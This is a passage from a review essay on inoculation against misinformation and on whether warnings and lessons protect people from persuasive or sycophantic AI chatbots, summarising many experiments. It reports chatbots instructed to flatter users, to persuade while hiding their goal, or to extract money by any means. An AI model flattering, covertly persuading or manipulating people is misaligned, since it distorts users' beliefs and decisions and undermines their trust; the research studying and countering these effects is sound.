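Even when a lesson changes behaviour, it may not protect people's beliefs. Chun, Durbin and colleagues, in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, taught about half of 3,007 Americans how "fake experts" make false claims about climate change and genetically modified food seem credible. Almost 93% of those taught could name the tactic afterwards. People who had the lesson were less likely to say they would click on headlines that quoted fake experts, but no more likely to choose headlines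 that quoted real ones. When they read a full misleading article, the lesson did not offset its effect on their beliefs.

### The dispute over the games

Early studies of the games focused on ratings of false news, which players judged less reliable after playing. But players who had come to distrust all news would also rate false news lower. Some researchers also collected ratings of true news but left them out of their main analysis or did not report them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the data behind five published papers, four about *Bad News* and one about *Go Viral!*, and separated discernment from response bias.

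Players rated headlines on seven-point scales, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment with the area under the curve (AUC) rather than d′. AUC is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Their measure of response bias, labelled suspicion in the table below, runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people become more inclined to rate everything as false.

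Four of the experiments had a control group that played Tetris or no game. The table shows Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's figures for these experiments before and after the game.

| Experiment | AUC, players | AUC, control group | Suspicion, players | Suspicion, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
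| *Bad News*, 54 players | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

After subtracting the control group's change, the players' AUC rose by only about 0.01 to 0.03. If they had to pick the true headline from each of 100 pairs, they would get about one to three more right. Suspicion rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more than in the control group. In the experiment with 58 players, the average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on the seven-point scale. Maertens (2020) suggests that this drop may reflect the particular headlines used, since the test included very few real ones.

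A survey of 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online had more favourable results. Their AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, a difference far too consistent to be chance. But the survey had no control group, and its only two true headlines were about events the media had covered extensively. Players already rated these headlines as highly reliable before the game, and might well have kept believing them even if they had become much more suspicious. Even so, suspicion rose more than discernment (0.40 standard deviations compared with 0.17).

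*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from four repetitions of an earlier *Bad News* experiment, with many more true tweets. Playing the game reduced belief in false tweets, as before, but it reduced belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount. The researchers point out that players may simply have started using lower numbers on the rating scale, without doubting the tweets more.

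The largest improvement came from a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, whose discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations after *Bad News*. However, everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might just have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian nationals and reversed the order for about half. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and suspicion did not change significantly either. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines may not explain the earlier result. The sample was too small to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one in the online survey.

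### Why the analyses disagree

Researchers who develop inoculation training have responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants and concluded that both games and videos consistently improve people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

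The two analyses conflict less about discernment than their conclusions suggest. An analysis of tens of thousands of people could detect an improvement of 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC, but one that small is hard to detect in groups of 50 or 100. The small experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed therefore provide little evidence against such an improvement. Players' average AUC never fell in those experiments, and it usually rose slightly.

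The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, but one reason may be that most of these tests used only a handful of headlines. In an experiment with 480 people, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared people who rated a set of headlines after playing *Bad News* with others who rated the same set before playing. Suspicion was 0.39 standard deviations higher after the game for one set, but only 0.07 higher for another. Whether the game appears to increase suspicion can therefore depend on which headlines the researchers chose.

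Videos may also affect people differently from games. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people. All three helped people detect manipulative content without changing how they saw other content, although only one clearly improved discernment. But the difference in format cannot be the whole explanation, because Simchon and colleagues found no increase in suspicion for games either.

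The analyses may also measure different skills. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe their outcome as telling true news from false, while Simchon and colleagues describe theirs as telling reliable news from unreliable. In the video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the two kinds of post differed in whether they used a manipulation technique, not in whether they were true. Pooling such experiments could show a real improvement in noticing techniques, but one that would not help someone decide what to believe.

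In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford cautions that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, combining them would not remove it, and the evidence would be much weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Stafford still finds inoculation more convincing than before the new analysis. The critics are not fully independent of each other either, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham both worked on the Indian experiment and their 2023 reanalysis used the developers' own data. The repetitions by Graham and colleagues are therefore especially valuable, and they support the critics.

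An earlier review by Lu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, does not settle the matter. It combined 42 studies with 42,530 people and found that inoculation made people better at telling credible news from misinformation, but only 12 of the studies reported that measure. Seabrooke and colleagues note that, in the experiments also included in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, Lu and colleagues found mostly lower ratings of real news.

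Inoculation probably improves discernment slightly, at least for the kinds of posts that researchers use. It is less clear how often it also makes people distrust true news, though *Bad News* seems to do so in at least some tests. That distrust could matter more than the small improvement, since most people see far more true news than false.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why *Bad News* might not improve discernment more. Players practise producing false news but learn little about recognising true news. The techniques may also be poor clues that a story is false, since reputable newspapers have published highly polarised coverage too. Recognising a technique helps people identify falsehoods only if it is meaningfully more common in false news than in true news.

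Practice with feedback addresses the first problem. Seabrooke and colleagues cite experiments that added exercises to *Bad News*, asking players to judge news items and then telling them whether they were right. In one with 882 players, discernment improved by 0.19 standard deviations, while suspicion fell slightly. In another, with 2,558 players, those who did the exercises improved by only 0.06, and those who played without them did not improve. Suspicion rose in both groups, but by less with the exercises (0.16 standard deviations) than without them (0.35). Seabrooke and colleagues regard the improvements in discernment as negligible, but the exercises may still limit the distrust that the game can cause.

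### Teaching techniques without teaching cynicism

In an experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this distrust with a short reminder. They first used an AI model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims across 51 languages. They sorted these strategies into 13 groups and measured how often each appeared and which appeared together. Conspiracy theories, for instance, tended to occur with appeals to fear and fabricated information. The researchers turned these findings into a briefing with three practice claims and feedback.

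They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One received no briefing, and another received an accuracy prompt. A third learned about the strategies, and a fourth read only a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false. The fifth received the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder. Everyone rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. An AI model had written all the false claims, so the experiment is more relevant to AI manipulation than most inoculation research, though participants read single claims rather than talking to a chatbot.

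The main measure of discernment was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. It was 0.23 points higher with the full briefing than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A secondary measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The full briefing seemed to help more with unfamiliar claims. On topics that people said they knew little about, it increased the difference between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar topics, the increase was only 0.04 points. This makes sense because people who don't know the facts have to rely more on how a claim is presented. Guo and colleagues had planned in advance to test whether familiarity mattered, but people rated their familiarity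 after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers.

Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points without making people more sceptical of true ones. People who learned about the strategies without the reminder did not become more cynical about true claims either, so the reminder may not be what protected people from cynicism in this experiment.

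The reminder did make a difference to an AI model. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the lesson about strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims as more believable and false ones as less believable. The same lesson can lead to indiscriminate doubt or to better judgement, but people and AI models may need different safeguards.

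Another problem with the experiment is that only 85% of people completed the briefings about strategies, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who remained may have been more motivated. When Guo and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated benefit stayed positive but became less precise. Even people who finished the full briefing named a strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% for people who had no briefing.

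The briefing might improve if it also taught how often true claims use each strategy. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims that Guo and colleagues analysed, more than three-quarters of which fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. If true claims appeal to authority just as often, readers can't use such an appeal to judge whether a claim is true.

### How quickly the effects fade

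Most studies test people immediately after training. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people in total, on how long the effects last. Different groups took the test immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after training. Some people also received a booster, a second round of training, after about 10 days.

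In the first experiment, people read an inoculation text about climate change and then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about its causes. The text's effect on perceived agreement among scientists was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of *Bad News* faded faster, from 0.78 immediately to 0.24 after 9 days, and was not statistically significant at 9 or 29 days. The *Bad News* experiment measured only how reliable people found misinformation, so it cannot show whether improved judgement or extra suspicion was fading.

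The video about emotional language had a smaller but longer-lasting effect. It initially improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.23 after 29 days. This does not necessarily mean that videos are better than games, because *Bad News* players have six techniques to remember and the video teaches only one. The text about climate change concerns a single issue, which may also make it easier to recall.

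Maertens and colleagues examined whether the effects fade because people forget the lesson or because they lose the motivation to defend themselves. McGuire's theory emphasises motivation, which the warning is supposed to create. The researchers measured memory with a multiple-choice quiz on the training, and motivation by asking people how much they wanted to resist misinformation. In their statistical models, memory consistently predicted resistance better than motivation did, and motivation contributed mainly by helping people remember.

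Such models cannot establish that memory causes resistance, because attentive people might both remember more and judge posts more carefully. The last experiment is a better test because it randomly assigned people to different boosters. One booster video repeated only the lesson on how to spot emotional manipulation, and another repeated only the warning. After 29 days, people who had seen the lesson booster were 0.44 standard deviations better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. The advantage was 0.26 with the warning booster and 0.23 with no booster. Showing the whole original video again produced an advantage of only 0.25, although it improved memory at least as much as the shorter lesson did.

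Memory therefore cannot explain everything. The *Bad News* experiment also suggests this, because a booster game clearly improved players' memory of the training, but after 29 days they did not rate misinformation as significantly less reliable than the control group did. The experiments do not rule out a role for motivation either. The booster that repeated the warning did not make people significantly more motivated, so it could not show the effect of greater motivation.

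## Warnings and lessons about persuasive AI

Most inoculation experiments test people on headlines and posts. Unlike these, chatbots can answer objections and adapt to the reader, so training that helps with headlines may not help in a conversation. Researchers have begun to test warnings and lessons on people who then talk to a persuasive AI, and the results depend heavily on the content of the warning. Some warnings that an AI is trying to change people's minds have roughly halved its influence, while warnings that the AI flatters its users have mainly lowered people's opinion of it. None of these experiments seems to have asked people to predict how well they would resist.

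### Labelling a chatbot as a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict made people less willing to repair it. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than a less flattering one and were more inclined to use it again.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues then tested whether labels could prevent this, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants had been through a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

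About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The simplest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another added a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most detailed banner also included a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

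The simple banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two banners about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective (by 0.11 standard deviations) and trust it less (by 0.11 to 0.18). People also said they were less likely to use it again, but they did not feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for.

After the conversation, people rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. None of the banners significantly affected these ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people perceive sycophantic AI without reliably reducing its influence.

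A non-significant result can also mean that an experiment was too imprecise to detect a modest effect, and the researchers had set a rule for this in advance. They would count a label as effective if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the direction of improvement, and as having no meaningful effect only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Any other result is inconclusive. In the table below, positive numbers mean that the label protected people.

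| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | By the rule | More willing to repair the conflict | By the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | Inconclusive, just | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | No meaningful effect |
| Flattery | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | Inconclusive | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | Inconclusive |
| Flattery and its harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Inconclusive | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | No meaningful effect |

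So only two of the six results show that a label did not help, and both are about willingness to repair the conflict. Either banner about flattery might have made people slightly less convinced that they were in the right.

The contrast between perception and influence is also weaker than it looks. The most detailed banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the banner groups with the unlabelled group on each outcome, but did not test whether the banners affected perceptions more than influence. Their experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's influence remained.

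Some further evidence suggests that labels do little against sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), which found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. These people were overconfident about what they knew, so the finding does not show that the labels made them overrate their resistance.

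Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings "may offer a false sense of protection", but they describe no measure of how protected people felt. The false sense of protection could equally be that of legislators who require the labels. Participants' answers suggest caution, since the flattery banners made them trust the chatbot less and want to use it less. If people then used it less, the labels would protect them even if each conversation stayed just as persuasive.

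### Failing to notice flattery

People who receive no warning often fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Most did not notice the sycophancy, and those who used chatbots more or knew the subject better were no more likely to notice it. One participant noticed that one chatbot warned about mistakes while the other only validated ideas, but wondered whether the wording of their prompts had caused the difference.

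That doubt is reasonable, because a chatbot agrees with people who are right as well as people who are wrong, and someone who could easily tell the difference might not have needed its advice. People may also take agreement as a sign that the chatbot is following instructions well.

People seem to recognise flattery more easily as observers. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that people who rated AI replies to conflict scenarios could tell supportive replies from excessively flattering ones. They trusted the AI less and thought it less competent once it became sycophantic. These drops seemed smaller for some relationship conflicts, where people may take strong agreement as emotional support.

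The two studies used different tasks, so this difference may not reflect another bias blind spot, in which people notice flattery aimed at others but miss it when it is aimed at them. Replies that range from harsh criticism to gushing praise are easier to compare than replies seen one at a time. A better test would show the same conversation to the person involved and to an observer, and ask both how much the chatbot flattered the person.

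Unnoticed flattery doesn't always do harm. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, examined 30 kinds of decision with 1,500 participants and found that AI advice, on average, moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the AI flattered them and mostly offered points in favour of what they already preferred. The advice apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this shift away from initial leanings.

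Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had expected the advice to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The AI in that study was typical of leading models in how sycophantic it was. Ibrahim and colleagues told theirs to take the user's side, so their results apply better to unusually sycophantic chatbots than to ordinary use.

### Why influence can survive recognition

Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that flattery continued to affect people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere. Chan and Sengupta attribute this to dual attitudes, meaning that people can hold a considered opinion that discounts the flattery alongside an automatic one that does not.

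Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A banner gives people a reason to think less of the chatbot, but the chatbot's influence may come from making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not significantly change that feeling. The researchers cite their earlier experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which conversations with sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because the label experiment did not vary how understood people felt while keeping the advice the same.

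Ibrahim and colleagues also mention the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that media influence other people more than oneself. People take health precautions when they believe they are at risk themselves, but a banner about what AI "may" do doesn't show whether the AI is doing it now.

A warning also can't supply what the chatbot left out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely than the other chatbot to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user who has read a warning may distrust the chatbot's praise, but they still haven't heard the other person's point of view.

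A chatbot can cause this problem without making false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as giving people evidence biased towards what they already believe. A LessWrong post, *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues at MIT. In that model, even a perfectly rational user who knows the AI might be sycophantic, and who sees only true information, can end up with false beliefs.

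A simple invented example shows how knowing about the risk can fail to remove it. Someone has quarrelled with a friend and thinks it equally likely that they were right or wrong. Each relevant fact has a two-thirds chance of favouring them if they were right, and a one-third chance if they were wrong. An honest chatbot mentions facts at random, while a sycophantic one mentions only favourable facts. The chatbot now mentions four true facts, all favourable. If the user thinks there is a probability *s* that the chatbot is sycophantic, the odds that they were right become:

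odds = [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (2/3)⁴] / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1/3)⁴]

| Believed chance that the chatbot is sycophantic | Resulting belief in being right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the chatbot is sycophantic, the four facts are no evidence of who was right, so the user should stay at 50%. Someone who takes a warning to mean a 10% chance of sycophancy still moves to 71%, and reasons correctly from that belief. The warning protects them well only if they think it probably applies to this conversation. Real people will not calculate like this. A warning that made them assume every chatbot was sycophantic would also stop them from learning anything from an honest one.

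People may also recognize an AI's influence and still be swayed because they don't object to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes an experiment in which 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and circumstances, but used the same evidence.

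Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. People whose first ranking differed more from the AI's moved further towards the AI's ranking, even though they thought its advice was less correct.

These people were aware of being influenced to some extent, but the stocks were about equally good, so they lost nothing obvious by changing their minds. Some may have thought the AI's points about their own circumstances were a good reason to change, so knowingly accepting its advice doesn't necessarily mean they failed to resist it.

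### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Many chatbot rules only require the chatbot to disclose that it is AI. Since 2 August 2026, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of notice with one that also revealed the chatbot's purpose.

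The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot for a campaign promoting a policy. They chose the policies from 60 on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot used the most persuasive strategy from those experiments, which was to rely on facts and evidence and hide its goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

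On a 100-point scale, the conversation shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The experiment ruled out the label changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction, which is good evidence that the label made little difference.

Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one. The result fits earlier research on written messages, such as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by Gallegos and colleagues (2025). Boissin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a conversation was about as persuasive when people thought they were talking to a human. Labels could still be useful on social media, where people may not know that a post came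 from an AI.

Revealing the instructions made people more aware of the attempt to persuade them. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they had argued against the chatbot more in their minds. They stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. The estimated effect was protective for all 60 policies. Because the notice revealed the chatbot's purpose, method and secrecy together, the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

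A notice like this relies on the honesty of the people running the chatbot. A dishonest campaign would have reason to leave it out or describe its purpose misleadingly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that describes chatbots in general, so it does not need the operator's cooperation. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the outcome by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined several opinion questions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance.

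Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, about as much as the general warning did. Naming the chatbot's aim may therefore add little once people know that someone could have instructed it to persuade them. However, the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%. The reduction averaged only about two points because some of the conversations changed attitudes very little even without a warning. They also distinguished the warning's effect from a general loss of trust in AI. That trust fell by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. But someone can keep trusting AI to check their spelling while dismissing everything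 it tells them about politics, so this does not show that the warning made people more discerning.

It is puzzling that these warnings worked when the flattery banners apparently did not. Differences in precision do not seem to explain this, because the notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and every confidence interval in the flattery experiment excludes a benefit that large. But the experiments measured very different outcomes, and it may be harder to change how people judge their own conduct than to reduce the effect of a conversation about policy.

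Another possible reason is that the successful warnings gave people someone to argue against. People learned that someone might have instructed the AI to change their minds, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment they responded by arguing back. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, so to resist it they would have to argue against themselves, and the banner gives them no opposing argument to start from.

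If this were the whole explanation, revealing a chatbot's instructions should have less effect on people who already agree with its position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such difference in how angry people became or how much they argued back. Agreeing with a policy is much less personal than believing you behaved well in a quarrel, so the explanation may still hold for flattery.

Evidence on commercial labels is less consistent with the idea that disclosure helps when it reveals a motive people did not already know about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr support that idea by citing Boerman and colleagues' (2017) study of sponsored Facebook posts. But in the e-book shop run by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels told shoppers about such a motive, and most still chose a promoted book. Perhaps a shopper who likes the look of a book has no reason to reject it because someone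 paid to promote it. The labels may also have helped more than that one experiment could detect.

### Resisting sound arguments

A warning that protects people from bad arguments may also make them reject good ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with an AI that argued for what most academic economists believe. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that the researchers classed as an economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. GPT-4.1 had three rounds to change their minds and was instructed to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

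Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other political party. Others also read about donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that suggested sympathy with that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians. The information was all genuine, but the researchers chose different facts for Republicans and Democrats. Another group read a more balanced notice that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts and is better treated as a helpful tool than as a definitive source.

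Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the even-handed notice made almost no difference. The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest warning.

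If the economists are right, the partisan warnings left people with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had. Some of the topics involved more than simple facts, and someone could reasonably want more than three rounds of conversation before changing their view of trade or government debt. But the warnings made people harder to persuade even though the AI had instructions to argue honestly.

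People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the AI. None of the warnings made people lazy or dismissive. Arguing back is often recommended as a defence against manipulation, but it is useful only if the person arguing gives way to better arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison think partisan loyalty drove the resistance, since the warnings portrayed the AI as belonging to the other political side.

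DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice had no effect, though it resembles the warning that halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Orchinik and Rand told people that AI can have motives and that others can instruct it to manipulate, while DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. People may guard more against an adviser with an agenda than against one that makes mistakes. But the experiments also used different topics and kinds of argument, so the wording may not explain the different results.

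After the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants how persuasive the AI had been. Compared with people who read no warning, those who read the strongest warning rated the AI 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their beliefs had also changed less. On average, then, their impressions were right about the direction of the difference. But the question was not about how often an AI could change their minds, so the answers cannot show whether they overestimated their resistance.

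Orchinik and Rand's 48% and DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% come from different warnings, so comparing them cannot show whether a warning improves discernment. To find out, researchers would need to give the same warning to people talking to an honest AI and to people talking to a manipulative one.

### Lessons about how AI works

Lessons take longer than warnings but could teach people to judge an AI for themselves. The tutorial by Fan and colleagues, in which people play the part of a language model in training, took about 15 minutes. The 274 participants in the final sample either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI, then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and a third helped people choose a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" ones.

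The lesson reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, so the number of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the group that watched the video, 32.4% gave money to the chatbot that used any means to persuade them. If the overall result applied equally there, the lesson would have cut that share to about 22%. The estimate is also very uncertain (p = 0.045), with a confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. No real money changed hands, although the researchers asked people to act as if it would.

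People who had taken the lesson were less persuaded by the charity as well as by the chatbot that tried to extract money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have made people resist persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate, but they also see signs that people could tell the two apart. Among people who agreed to give something, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43.18 compared with $60.82).

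These averages leave out everyone who gave nothing. The lesson changed who gave, so the givers in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. There were also few of them. A fairer comparison would include the people who gave nothing and test whether the lesson reduced payments to the manipulative chatbot more than it reduced donations to the charity.

Fan and colleagues also report that people who had taken the lesson rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. They find this encouraging because they consider the hotel scenario ethical persuasion. But the chatbot often presented information in a biased way and appealed to scarcity to promote the featured hotels, so the higher ratings could mean that the lesson made some people too trusting. People who took the lesson also rated the chatbot as more persuasive, even though they were, if anything, less likely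 to choose a featured hotel.

It isn't clear how the lesson worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but people who rated themselves higher were not noticeably harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the video, so greater distrust does not explain the effect either. People may have learned something that the questionnaire did not measure. The result was also close to the threshold of significance, so the effect may be much smaller than it appears.

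Another short lesson had a less promising result, which Puppart and Aru (2025) report in their title: *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the study to support the idea that people rely more on an AI system when they falsely believe they understand it. But it is weak evidence that lessons backfire, because a lesson can fail to reduce reliance without increasing it.

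In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that debates with people to help them practise refuting false health claims. Each of the 65 participants completed four lessons on different topics. In each lesson, they rated how certain they were of a true claim, prepared to defend it in one of several ways or not at all, and then read a convincing article against it. Debating the chatbot protected participants' certainty better than reading about the topic or writing their own refutations, after adjusting for how susceptible they were at the start.

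They describe the advantage over the older methods as nuanced, and the sample was small. The article came straight after the training and was a fixed text, so it could not respond to what people had learned to say. It was also always wrong, so someone who became more stubborn would have done as well on this test as someone who became better at judging evidence.

A school workshop offers a better test of judgement, although it did not involve persuasion. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised judging whether a prompt suited its purpose and whether the answer was good enough. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, some of which lacked important information.

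Pupils who had attended the workshop rejected 48.5% of the poor prompts and 25.6% of the good ones, while a comparison group rejected 33.3% and 20.8%. If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well pupils told the two apart, was about 0.62 for the workshop group and about 0.38 for the comparison group. This difference could be due to chance. The workshop group was also more willing to reject prompts in general (c = 0.35, compared with 0.62).

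The evidence on how pupils judged the answers is stronger. The chatbot usually gave good answers to good prompts and poor answers to poor ones, and pupils in the workshop group were significantly better at telling the two apart. When pupils in this group had accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the pupils who attended, 27 missed the test. The chatbot was also not set up to mislead anyone. Still, the study had pupils practise on good and bad material and tested them on both, which experiments on persuasive AI have generally not done. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about how they monitor their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

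## Phishing training and what employees do afterwards

Most experiments on inoculation and AI warnings test people within minutes of the intervention, and the participants know they are in a study. Phishing trials are more realistic because employers can send simulated attacks and record who clicks, and employees usually know that such tests happen but not which emails are tests. These trials are the best available evidence on whether training against manipulation changes what people do in ordinary life.

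Large employers mostly train their staff in two ways. In an annual course, everyone watches videos about online threats and answers quiz questions. In embedded training, the employer sends simulated phishing emails throughout the year, and only employees who fall for one see a page explaining the mistake. This method assumes that people learn best right after an error.

Recent large field trials have mostly found small benefits, no benefit or even harm. Employees in the trials described here were not asked to predict how often they would click, so the results measure their resistance but cannot show whether they overestimated it.

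### A trial with almost 20,000 hospital employees

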